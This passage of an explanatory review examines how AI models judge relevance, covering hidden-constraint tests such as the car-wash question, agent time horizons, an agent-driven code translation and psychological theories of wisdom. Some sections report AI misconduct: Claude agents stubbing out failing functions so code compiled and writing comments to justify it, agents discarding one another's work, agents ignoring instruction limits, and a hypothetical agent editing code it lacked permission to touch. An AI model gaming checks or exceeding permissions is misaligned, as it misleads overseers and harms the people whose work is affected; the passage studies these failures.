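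Filtering is worth testing in itself. Gema and colleagues point out that search tools return loosely related documents and that users often supply more context than a task needs, so a model that tries to use everything will make mistakes in ordinary work. Longer lists would make the tests more realistic, but they would still test filtering. If a prompt describes forty objects in a kitchen, including a strip of heart tablets in a teacup, the person who wrote the prompt has already noticed the tablets. To test finding, a researcher has to leave out the deciding fact, as several studies did in 2026 with questions about a trip to a car wash.

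## 2026: tests in which the deciding fact is left unsaid

In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that a car needed washing and the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. The question has a hidden constraint, an unstated fact that decides whether a proposed action can achieve its goal. Here, the car has to be at the car wash. The question tests whether a chatbot can find the deciding fact itself, which the distractor tests do not.

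Within a week, Wunderlich put the question to 53 models for Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one service, and reported the results in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Each model had to pick one of the two options and give a reason. On a single attempt, 42 chose walking. When Wunderlich asked each model ten times, 33 were never right and only five were right every time, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and xAI's Grok-4. OpenAI's GPT-5 was right seven times.

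Some of the right answers were given for reasons unrelated to washing the car. Perplexity's Sonar chose driving, arguing that walking burns calories and producing food takes energy, so walking 50 metres pollutes more than driving. On ten further attempts it gave much the same argument but chose walking every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but still chose walking.

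### Would people get it right?

A human baseline of 71.5% comes from the same article. Wunderlich had Rapidata, a company that collects quick judgments from large numbers of people, put the same two options to 10,000 of them, and 71.5% chose driving. Seven of the 53 models did better than that. (The article claims that people beat 48 of the models, but its own scores make it 46.)

Wunderlich describes the respondents as having "two buttons and no time to think", so the figure probably reflects haste as well as judgment. It doesn't mean that more than a quarter of people would set off for a car wash without the car. People also check their plans as they go and would soon notice the missing car, whereas a chatbot that gives one piece of advice has no later step in which to correct it.

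Some people complained that the question was unclear, since the user might want to walk over to check the queue, or the car might already be there. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, the researcher Marina Danilevsky describes such puzzles as tests of whether a model can work out what the user intends, and points out that a chatbot that always asked "What do you mean?" would drive people crazy. The complaint has some merit, but it doesn't explain the models' answers. According to Wunderlich, the wrong answers all argued that the distance is short and that walking saves fuel and is better for the environment. A model that thought the question was about the queue would presumably have mentioned it.

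Danilevsky also thinks the models have since learned this particular question, because it spread so widely online. If so, a newer model that answers it correctly may only be repeating a well-known answer.

### Why a right answer can mislead

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic difficulty in *The Model Says Walk*. A model might recommend driving because the car has to be at the car wash, or because it has learned that driving is the safe answer to questions of this type. Its answer is right either way. To tell which explanation is correct, a researcher has to change the question so that the car isn't needed. If the user only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, the answer should change to walking, and a model that has learned to favor driving in general will get it wrong.

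This is the standard of responsiveness applied to a fact that nobody has stated. Li and colleagues test it first by varying the distance. They used seven models whose weights are public, which let them read off the exact probability of each answer. For each distance d they calculated a score:

s(d) = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

The score is positive when the model favours walking and negative when it favours driving. Li and colleagues calculated it at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, once for a trip to the car wash and once for a trip to a coffee shop. The coffee shop score should start high and fall with distance, while the car wash score should be negative throughout. They say that a constraint "gates" the decision if it makes the score negative and equal at every distance.

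None of the models produced such a line. The car-wash score fell with distance much as the coffee score did, but it started lower. At 10 metres, for example, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B scored 8.4 for coffee and 4.9 for the car wash. These scores mean it treated walking as about 4,400 times as likely as driving for coffee, and about 130 times as likely for the car wash. It first favoured driving to the coffee shop at 5 kilometres and to the car wash at 2 kilometres. The purpose of the trip therefore affects the answer, but less than the short distance does.

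Six of the seven models favoured walking in every phrasing of the car-wash question. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving in every phrasing, but its score also fell with distance. Its preference for walking was weak even for coffee 10 metres away (a score of 0.9), so a modest shift was enough to make the score negative. Its answers to the car-wash question alone would have suggested that it understood the constraint better than the other models.

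A model can decide well without a flat line. Li and colleagues ran similar tests in which the constraint was that a cheaper shop didn't offer the service, or that a purchase was too heavy to carry home. The scores still varied with price or distance, but the constraint usually shifted them far enough that most models were right at every value. In the car-wash case, the shift is too small. The researchers read the probabilities before the model had written anything, so the method measures its immediate leaning. A model that reasons at length first might do better.

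### A hundred pairs

To find out how widespread the failure is, Li and colleagues wrote 500 prompts, called the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), and gave them to 14 models. On the prompts with a hidden constraint, the models were right 84% of the time on average. They did worst on "presence" constraints, where some object has to be at the destination, as with the car wash. They averaged 61.5% on these, against 82% to 93% on other kinds, such as a shop being closed or not offering the service. Weakening the obvious but misleading cue helped here too, raising accuracy from 70% to 84% on 19 scenarios that came in several versions.

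HOB also contains versions without the constraint, but these often differ from the originals in other ways. Li and colleagues therefore built CORE-100, a more careful set of 100 pairs in which a small edit removes the constraint. In one pair, the edit replaces "couch" with "lamp", which a person on foot can carry. Five human raters judged each version, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four agreed on the better action in each version and the edit reversed their choice. This answers most of the complaint about ambiguity, since a question that people read in different ways would not have passed.

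Each pair offers a cautious action, such as driving, which is right when the constraint applies, and a shortcut, such as walking, which is right when it doesn't. Li and colleagues define a model's selectivity as:

S = p(A) − p(R)

Here p(A) is how often the model chooses the cautious action when the constraint is active, and p(R) is how often it does so when the constraint is removed. A perfect model scores 1. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the cautious action every time when the constraint was active and 18% of the time when it was removed, so its selectivity is 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82. The human raters scored 0.867.

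| | Cautious action, constraint active | Cautious action, constraint removed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Human raters | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 |
| A model that is always cautious | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |

The hypothetical model in the bottom row shows why ordinary accuracy misleads. It would get full marks on a test that contains only questions with an active constraint, although the constraint has no influence on its answers. Across both versions it would be right only half the time. Real models show a smaller gap. GPT-5.4 was right on 92% of the questions with an active constraint, but on only 80.5% of all the questions. All ten models that Li and colleagues tested chose the cautious action without reason more often than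 they missed a real constraint, so a test with only active constraints overstates how well each of them does. It also changes their ranking, since Opus 4.6 comes first on active constraints and fourth on selectivity.

Selectivity gives the two kinds of mistake equal weight, although one is usually worse. Someone who drives to fetch a lamp wastes a little petrol, but someone who walks to fetch a couch can't bring it home. A company might reasonably prefer a chatbot that leans towards caution. But selectivity is the right measure of whether the hidden fact decides the answer.

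DeepSeek V4 Pro was the only model to score above the human raters, but the difference is too small to mean much. The uncertainty range for its score, 0.82 to 0.92, includes the raters' 0.867. The human score is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same ratings to decide which pairs to keep. V4 Pro seems to have done about as well as people on these questions.

The presence items were still the hardest. On average, the ten models chose the cautious action 73% of the time when a presence constraint applied, and at least 92% of the time for every other kind of constraint. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they chose driving only 46% of the time on average. Li and colleagues' conclusion that frontier models have not solved the car-wash problem is too sweeping, because Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes on active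 presence constraints and V4 Pro was right 96% of the time. GPT-5.4, however, was right only 47% of the time, and it is unclear why, since it got every other kind of question right.

Stating the constraint helped the models that tended to miss it. Meta's Llama 4 Scout scored 16 percentage points higher when the prompt added a clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry" than when it added an irrelevant clause of the same length about the couch's grey cover. The irrelevant clause alone made almost no difference. Llama could therefore use the fact well enough once the prompt stated it, so much of its difficulty was in identifying the fact on its own.

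### Prompts that seem to help

If a model tends to overlook constraints, the obvious remedy is to tell it to look for them. This appears to work very well in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026). Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 about a car wash 100 metres away, 20 times with each of six prompts.

| What the prompt added | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| The role of an expert adviser | 0% |
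| The role and facts about the user | 30% |
| The role and a reasoning method called STAR | 85% |
| The role, STAR and the facts | 95% |
| All of these and further background | 100% |

STAR stands for situation, task, action and result, and people normally use it to prepare answers for job interviews. The model had to write down the task before recommending anything. In all 17 successful answers with STAR and no user facts, it described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three failures it described the task in terms of the person. Once the model has written that the car must get there, it can use that sentence in the rest of its answer.

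The 30% result is more surprising, because the prompt stated that the user was at home and that the car, a Honda Civic, was in the driveway, and the model still usually recommended walking. The prompt didn't state that a car must be at the car wash to be washed, which is the fact that connects the car's location with the decision. Jo nevertheless takes the result to show that the model had every fact it needed. The model evidently had this unstated knowledge, because when Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, it corrected itself in 19 of the 20 trials that had begun with the bare question.

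Less than two weeks later, Jo (2026) reported in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* that the remedy often failed inside a longer prompt. With the same short STAR prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 trials. When Jo put the STAR instructions inside the 60-line prompt of InterviewMate, a commercial interview coach, the model was right in none of 20 trials with one user's profile and in 30% of trials with another's.

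Jo thinks the longer prompt's instruction to "lead with specifics" made the model commit to an answer before it had worked through the task. In a separate trial, the model opened with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the STAR steps, concluded that the car had to be there and ended by recommending driving. Jo's explanation is plausible, but the longer prompt differed from the short one in dozens of ways, and Jo didn't test the instruction by itself.

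Neither of Jo's studies included a version of the question without the constraint, so neither can rule out that STAR simply makes the model favour driving. All 100 of Sonnet 4.6's correct answers mentioned that the car had to be there, which is some evidence against this. Still, the same prompt might lead a model to invent a reason to drive when the user only wants a gift card.

To check for that, Li and colleagues tried three prompts on four models, asking them to think step by step, to list the conditions that had to be true for the goal to succeed, or to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations produced a statistically reliable improvement in selectivity, with DeepSeek R1's score rising by 0.04 when it was asked to break the goal into steps. Half of the estimated effects were negative.

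Listing conditions had seemed to help on HOB, where it raised the share of prompts that GPT-5.4 got right on all ten attempts from 66% to 75%. On CORE-100, it barely changed the model's accuracy on active constraints and made unnecessary caution more common. Another prompt, which told R1 to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable, had a worse effect, reducing R1's selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53. R1 still answered the questions with real constraints as well as before, but treated many of the others as if they had constraints too.

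Most of these models, including Opus 4.6, had little room to improve because they were nearly always right when a constraint applied. But GPT-5.4 missed more than half of the presence items, and none of the three prompts corrected more than a few of its answers. STAR might have done better, but Li and colleagues didn't try it. For now, Jo's 85% comes from only one question and one model.

The way researchers mark answers can also hide unnecessary caution. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mark a sample of answers using notes that described the original constraint. On versions of the questions without that constraint, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. When they gave it only the question, the correct answer and the model's response, it made no mistakes.

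### Knowing a fact and not using it

Asking whether to walk or drive shows the model that it has to choose between two options. People often ask for help with a plan without suggesting that anything might be wrong with it. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested this harder case with SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 requests for help with plans that cannot work. In these requests, someone wants to carry water in a slotted spoon, fill a battery-electric car at a petrol station, or pay with a photograph of banknotes. The requests contain an average of about six numbers each, giving costs, times or quantities, which can prompt the model to start calculating.

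A model passes only if it points out that the plan is impossible and doesn't carry on as if it would work. The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, passed on 54.8% of the requests. GPT-5.5 passed on 45.5%, and eight models passed on fewer than 30%. Models did worse when a request contained more numbers.

These figures don't measure how often models make such mistakes in everyday use. Wu and colleagues tested each candidate request on strong models, including Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and kept the ones those models got wrong. When a model spotted the problem too easily, they had another model rewrite the request to hide it better. They say they designed the set to expose weaknesses. They didn't test people on the requests, so nobody knows how many a hurried person would get wrong.

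DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had the best selectivity on CORE-100, avoided only 14.4% of the traps. The selection of difficult items may explain part of this low score. But the tasks also differ, and a model that chooses well between two stated actions may not question a plan that a user presents as settled. Such a model is closer to Dennett's first robot, R1, which carried out its plan to fetch the battery even though it had the fact about the bomb in its memory.

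In many cases a model noticed the problem and went ahead anyway. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, did this for 44% of the requests. Wu and colleagues report that it complied in 86% of the cases where it recognised a trap, but this overstates the rate because it excludes the cases where the model recognised the trap and declined, which made up 27% of all requests.

Wu and colleagues then took the cases in which four of the models had noticed the problem but complied anyway, and asked those models about the underlying fact without the surrounding task. Each model answered correctly more than 90% of the time. They conclude that the failures come from suppressed rather than missing knowledge. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) draws a similar distinction in its title.

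The conclusion is probably right, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. A model that has just written that a slotted spoon won't hold water obviously has that knowledge. Cases in which the model never mentioned the problem would be more informative, but Wu and colleagues didn't retest them. Jo's follow-up question is better evidence, since it drew the right answer from a model that had usually shown no sign of taking the car's location into account. However, it was a leading question that picked out the relevant fact for the model.

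A model can also identify the deciding fact and then fail to use it in its answer. *The Carwash Test, Part II*, by the blogger chorrocks, describes an attempt in which DeepSeek R1 reached the right answer in its written reasoning, then began treating the question as a riddle and finally recommended walking.

Wu and colleagues got much better results by adding an instruction to check whether the task was feasible. But SaliTrap contains no feasible requests, so a model that had started calling every request infeasible would improve just as much. Given the results on CORE-100, it would be unwise to accept such a remedy before testing it on feasible plans.

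### The newest models

Nearly all the models in these studies date from before July 2026. *FDE-Gym* (October 2026) tests several newer ones, but as agents that build working systems rather than as chatbots that give everyday advice. In its easiest version, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.82 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 0.73. When the problem was still stated correctly but the agents had to find its constraints, their scores fell to 0.62 and 0.39.

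Having to find the constraints lowered the scores of Opus 5.5, Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 0.28 on average. The harder versions, in which the client described only a symptom or asked for the wrong solution, lowered them by only another 0.04. The researchers had expected agents to go most badly wrong in these harder versions.

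## 2025 and 2026: relevance over long tasks

A chatbot that recommends walking to the car wash makes one decision. An agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files, may take thousands of actions on a single task. After each action, it has to work out what has changed and what to look at next. This is close to the problem McCarthy and Hayes started with, and agents now handle it well enough to finish some very long jobs.

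### What a time horizon measures

The best-known evidence is in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, has a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it has paid skilled people to do the task and recorded how long they took. It runs each AI agent on every task six times and fits a curve of this form:

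P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β is how steeply the agent's success falls as tasks get longer. The remaining number, h, is the agent's time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is the length of task, in human working time, that the agent should complete half the time. (It isn't how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.)

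In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. That doesn't make the agent dependable on a 16-hour job. If β were 0.6, for example, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would succeed on 77% of four-hour tasks and 80% of tasks that take about three hours.

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Shorter horizons are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that if the human completion times were wrong by as much as people's times typically differ, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but their rate of growth would hardly change. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to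 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Even so, long horizons are evidence about relevance, because what METR counts as a long task can't be split into independent short ones. METR's typical example is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems don't count, since a thousand people could do one each. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 2025 paper that introduced the measure, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. To adapt to a mistake, an agent must first notice that something has gone wrong, which is what Dennett wanted a snack-making robot to do when it found a glass glued to the shelf.

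But METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, and a program can score them. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers, who have little background knowledge of the project. It also reports that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a much larger job from May 2026, in which agents translated Bun, Sumner's widely used toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 worked on the translation at once, with one engineer in charge, and the new version passed all of Bun's tests after 11 days. Sumner estimates that the work would have taken three engineers about a year.

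He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he isn't a neutral witness. But some outside evidence suggests the result is in use. Willison (2026), who writes a programming blog, looked in his copy of Anthropic's Claude Code and found the number of a Bun version that had not yet been generally released.

In code translation, a line often depends on facts that appear nowhere near it. In one place, a copy of Claude wrote Rust code that handed a data pipe to another library to close. The code looked right and compiled, but the library closes pipes a moment later, after Rust would have released the pipe's memory. The library would then have been using freed memory. Nothing in the line that closes the pipe indicates this timing, so the translator has to think of it unprompted, as with the spoon in the teacup.

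Another copy of Claude caught this mistake. Two reviewing copies checked each piece of work. They saw only the changed code, not the first copy's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. This is good evidence that a model can find a relevant fact that nobody has pointed out. But Sumner doesn't say how many false alarms the reviewers raised, so we can't tell how selective they were.

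The project also had an unusually complete frame. The old program defined what the new one should do in almost every case. Before the translation began, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Once the code existed, the Rust compiler produced a list of about 16,000 errors, sorted by file, which the agents used to see where to look next. After that they had Bun's own tests, which make more than a million checks and work regardless of the language Bun is written in. The number of failing test files fell from 972 at the first full run to 23 two days later.

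A failed test shows that something is wrong without showing what, so the agents still had to find the causes in a very large program. But they seldom had to ask themselves whether they had forgotten anything, the open-ended question that defeated Dennett's robots, because the tests checked for that.

Mistakes got through where the tests had gaps. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, or things that had stopped working, all since repaired. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, Zig's "assert" check always runs the code inside it, while Rust leaves its version out of the finished product, along with the code inside. In one case, that code included a step needed to reload web pages after an edit, so reloading worked in the developers' test builds but failed for some users.

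In another regression, a model had used 64 as a temporary stand-in for a block size that should have been 2,048. The model noted in a comment that a later phase would supply the real value, but no later phase did, and some real projects ran into the lower limit.

Sumner supplied part of the frame as he went along. When he asked for all the parts of the program to compile, Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty ones. These compiled, but Sumner wanted a program that worked. He noticed long comments justifying these workarounds and told the reviewers to reject any code that needed a paragraph to justify it. The agents applied his rule across the whole program, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

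### Keeping track of what changed

The tests in *ProRAC* are much smaller, but they isolate the step of updating a description after an action. They use three collections of questions about simple worlds, such as stacked blocks, crates on pallets, or a grid of connected places. A typical question describes the starting state, lists up to 19 actions and asks whether certain statements are true at the end.

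*ProRAC* has a language model extract the starting state, the actions and the question. It then calls the model once for each action, giving it the current state, that action and a plain-English account of what every action requires and does. The model checks whether the action is possible and writes out the new state of every object. After the last action, the model compares the question with the final state.

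The method got everything right with all three models tested on the easiest collection, which has at most five actions per question. Results varied on the longer questions. The table gives scores for tracking the state of a world in two settings from the collection with the longest questions.

| Model | Crates, asked directly | Crates, with *ProRAC* | Grid, asked directly | Grid, with *ProRAC* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
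| GPT-4o | 74% | 95% | 80% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76% | 82% | 73% | 69% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82% | 66% | 67% | 60% |

In the other settings, the method usually helped the two larger models but often did not help GPT-4o mini. *ProRAC* suggests that the grid was hard because the starting description lists every connection between places, which makes the relevant facts hard to find.

The models' frame-problem errors included changing the recorded state of objects that the action didn't affect. In one ramification error, a model moved a block onto the table but didn't record that the block underneath was now clear. Models also invented extra conditions for an action and declared it impossible, which *ProRAC* connects with the qualification problem. *ProRAC* doesn't count how often each kind of mistake occurred, and all three models are now old.

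The changes to unrelated objects may be partly due to the method. Unlike the early planning program STRIPS, *ProRAC* has the model write out every object again after every action, and each time the model may alter something by accident. An ordinary program could instead store the state, with the model supplying only the changes.

Coding agents already work roughly that way. When an agent edits one file in Bun, the other files stay unchanged on disk, and no model has to remember or deduce this. An agent that is unsure what a file contains can read it again, much as Rodney Brooks's robots kept checking their surroundings, though it still has to know which file to reread. Keeping the files on disk probably explains some of the difference between errors with a few crates and success with half a million lines of code.

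### Research questions without a test suite

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when nobody supplies the tests. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when a model's data has changed. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model usage and access to powerful computers. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

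The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable, but both papers were still clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6.

One reason was that the agents misjudged how important different flaws were. AI reviewers read their drafts and found many of the faults that the human experts later found. One pointed out that the personas paper used hand-picked traits that made "the friendliest possible case". The experts thought such choices of data were among the most damaging flaws, but the AI reviews listed them among many minor complaints, and the agents gave them similar weight. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have changed the data or the approach.

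The agents also gave too much weight to early results. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on small tests. When one AI reviewing tool gave much more favorable reviews than the others, both agents cited those reviews in their final reports. Viet Nguyen, who graded one of the papers, found it "impossible to quickly distill what is noise and what is important".

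This failure differs from the ones in the car-wash tests because the deciding fact was stated in text available to the agent, but the agent judged its importance poorly. Alternatively, the agents may have identified the serious flaws but couldn't find a remedy, so adding a caveat was the best they could do. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the root cause was poor judgment, a lack of creativity or fixation on an early belief.

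Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Nobody gave a human researcher the same question and six days to answer it, and the original authors had spent months. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures, although that agent found a more realistic dataset.

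In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update includes tasks that depend on judgment, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Models continued to improve on tasks with checkable answers.

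Naam makes a related argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's data on its own research work. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than METR's trend would predict. Naam attributes this to the messiness of real work. That is plausible, but messiness includes vague goals and waiting for colleagues as well as facts that nobody has mentioned, so the gap can't be attributed to poor relevance judgment alone.

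### What stays in the context

A six-day project produces far more text than a model can process at once, so the software around the model has to drop some of it, usually by replacing the older part with a summary. This is called compaction. The agent can also save notes and files outside its context and fetch them later, or hand part of the job to another copy of the model that starts with a clean context.

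All of these require a guess about relevance before the need arises. A summary of Monday's work has to contain whatever will matter on Thursday. An agent that can fetch its notes will still look one up only if something reminds it that the note might help. Dennett made the same point about people who rely on remembering past blunders.

Kirgis and colleagues think compaction harmed their agents' work. The agents acknowledged rules about how long to spend exploring and later ignored them. Both of the agents' papers exceeded the page limit, and the conference could have rejected them unread for that alone. One agent never used the paid review its instructions required.

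But compaction may not fully explain the failures. A software fault also wiped the agents' working context 14 times in one run and five times in the other, yet the two runs failed in much the same ways. In the repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model reread nearly all of its instructions at every turn, and the research was still weak. Losing track of the page limit and misjudging what makes a good paper are probably separate problems, and better memory would fix only the first.

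Leaving information out of a model's context can also help. Sumner's reviewers did not see the first copy's reasoning, so that its preference for finishing the job would not influence them. *ProRAC* suggests that its method works partly because each call contains less text. But the method also gives the model more calls in which to work, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shorter text.

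### Side effects and permission

Suppose a robot told to fetch a teacup as quickly as possible knocks over a teapot that its orders didn't mention. AI safety researchers call such damage a side effect, and ruling it out is closely related to the frame problem. Logicians in 1969 needed a short way to state that fetching a cup leaves the teapot where it was, while the robot's designer needs a short way to require the robot to leave it there, without listing everything else in the kitchen.

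The natural shortcut is again a default, which tells the robot to change as little as possible beyond its task. Inertia is mostly true of the world, but it causes trouble as an instruction, because a robot can't make tea without using up the milk, and somebody has to decide which changes count. Counting the altered facts would not help. Switching off Fodor's fridge would alter a fact about every particle in the universe, since each would stop being a fridgeon, and so it would rank as far worse than breaking an heirloom teapot.

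The Bun project had a real case two minutes into the main translation. One copy of Claude ran a command that sets aside all unfinished changes in a folder, another ran the command that brings them back, and then a copy ran one that throws unfinished changes away. These commands are routine for a programmer working alone, but dozens of copies were sharing the folder, and they disrupted one another's work. Sumner added a rule against these commands and the translation resumed. The copies had apparently not taken one another into account, but they followed the rule once they had it.

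Cases in which an agent exceeds its permissions are harder to interpret. An agent repairing one program might find that the fault is in another team's code, which it has the access but not the permission to edit. If it edits the code anyway, it may never have considered whose code it was, or it may have considered this but prioritized finishing the repair. It may also have read on the first day that it shouldn't edit that code, but by the third day have been working from a summary that left this out.

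The first and last of these are failures of relevance in the sense of the frame problem. The other is a failure to give a known fact enough weight. The result is the same for the team whose code has changed, but the remedies differ, and a researcher can try to tell the cases apart:

- Repeat the limit just before the agent acts. If the agent now stops, it had probably overlooked or lost the limit.
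- Make compliance more costly, for example by leaving no permitted way to finish. If the agent breaks the limit more often, it is weighing permission against success.
- Grant permission and leave everything else unchanged. An agent that still refuses is cautious in general and is not responding to permission.

The first check is imperfect because repeating a rule also makes it sound more important. Reading the agent's written reasoning helps, although a model may leave out something that affected its choice. Both kinds of failure seem to occur. Sumner's agents stopped when they had the rule, whereas many of the models Wu and colleagues tested wrote that a plan could not work but continued with it anyway.

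If an agent has overlooked a limit, telling it may be enough. If it knows the limit but gives it too little weight, another reminder is a poor safeguard, and it's better to remove the agent's ability to do the damage. Sumner similarly wrote that tests that could overload the computer needed "stronger isolation than 'please'". He put hard limits on memory and processor use, but the computer still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

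## Does relevance complete a list of wisdom's traits?

An agent may reason carefully, admit uncertainty and accept correction, yet still edit another team's code because it never considered whose code it was. Psychologists include traits like these in their lists of what makes people wise. If someone can have every trait on such a list and still overlook the fact that decides a case, the list is incomplete, and the ability to judge relevance is an obvious candidate for what is missing.

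### What is on the lists

In a preprint of their paper on wise machines, Johnson and colleagues compare five theories that break wisdom into components. Two are the Berlin and Wise Reasoning models. A third, Balance Theory, is about weighing one's own interests against those of other people and society, and the short term against the long term. The MORE Life Experience Model includes openness, reflection and control of one's emotions. The Three-Dimensional Model includes curiosity about life, compassion and a readiness to question one's beliefs.

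Researchers have also tried to agree on a single list. They surveyed scientists who study wisdom, met in Toronto in July 2019 to argue out their differences, and published a "common wisdom model" in 2020 in *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World*. Igor Grossmann was the first author, and Vervaeke was a co-author.

The common model has two parts, perspectival metacognition and moral aspirations. Metacognition means monitoring and managing one's own thinking, and the perspectival kind deals with problems that affect other people and look different from different points of view. *The Missing Links*, a 2020 commentary, lists its components as balancing viewpoints, humility about one's knowledge, adapting to context and taking multiple perspectives. The moral aspirations, as quoted from the paper in the notes to *The Science of Wisdom*, a podcast interview with Grossmann, are to balance one's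 own interests with other people's, to pursue truth, and to keep humanity as a whole in view.

Johnson and colleagues, who include Grossmann, concentrate on metacognition. People have many strategies for producing a possible answer, such as rules of thumb, stories about what caused what, and formal calculation. These often conflict, as "look before you leap" does with "he who hesitates is lost". In the version of their paper published in 2026, they argue that people use metacognition to seek the information a strategy needs, choose between strategies that conflict, and check that the result makes sense. They add that metacognition "does not exhaust" wisdom, because most theories also include concern for others.

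Other psychologists soon proposed additions to the common model. Lees and Young (2020), in *A Theory of Wisdom Needs Theory of Mind*, argued for adding the ability to work out what other people think and want. Others complained that the model neglects emotion. Relevance is therefore one of several proposed additions, and including it would be a small change unless it has some special relation to what the model already includes.

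### Wisdom as the opposite of foolishness

Vervaeke and Ferraro think it does. In their 2013 chapter, Vervaeke and Ferraro complain that psychologists had described the features of wise people and said little about how anyone becomes wise. (The field has since moved in their direction. Grossmann and Weststrate, in *Navigating the Unknown*, describe a shift from studying rare wise individuals to studying the processes behind sound judgment.)

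They start from foolishness, which they distinguish from ignorance. Someone with a good theory of marriage can give a friend useful advice and still ruin their own marriage. That person already has enough facts about marriage, but needs to see which ones should matter to them and to act differently as a result.

A chessboard puzzle shows how much can depend on this. A board has 64 squares, so 32 dominoes can cover it if each covers two adjacent squares. If two diagonally opposite corners are removed, can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62 squares? People try one arrangement after another without success, and usually can't prove that it's impossible. The proof is short for anyone who considers the colours, which everybody can see from the start. Every domino covers one black square and one white, but opposite corners have the same colour, so the board now has 32 squares of one colour and 30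 of the other.

Telling people to look for an insight doesn't work well. Vervaeke and Ferraro cite an experiment on a different puzzle, in which people have to join nine dots with four connected lines. People usually fail because they treat the dots as a square they must stay inside, and telling them to go outside it helped very little. Li and colleagues got similarly weak results when they told language models to list the conditions a plan depends on.

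Vervaeke and Ferraro also try to explain why intelligent people stay foolish. They borrow the psychologist David Perkins's idea that a way of seeing a situation can reinforce itself. For example, a depressed man who takes a friend's silence as rejection may stop calling, hear from the friend even less, and take that as further evidence. More facts won't help him much while he interprets each one the same way.

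On their theory, a wise person needs two habits. Active open-mindedness means looking for one's own biases and correcting them with explicit reasoning. Mindfulness means noticing how one is paying attention, so that one can change how one sees the situation. An ability they call sophrosyne, a Greek word, coordinates the two. A person with sophrosyne doesn't have to resist temptation, because tempting things no longer stand out. People can cultivate it by imagining how somebody wiser would see their situation, as followers of the philosopher Epicurus did with him.

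This is also a list, but Vervaeke and Ferraro have a theory of how its items fit together, in which relevance realization underlies all of them. If they are right, the other traits operate on relevance.

### Two advisers and a flooded road

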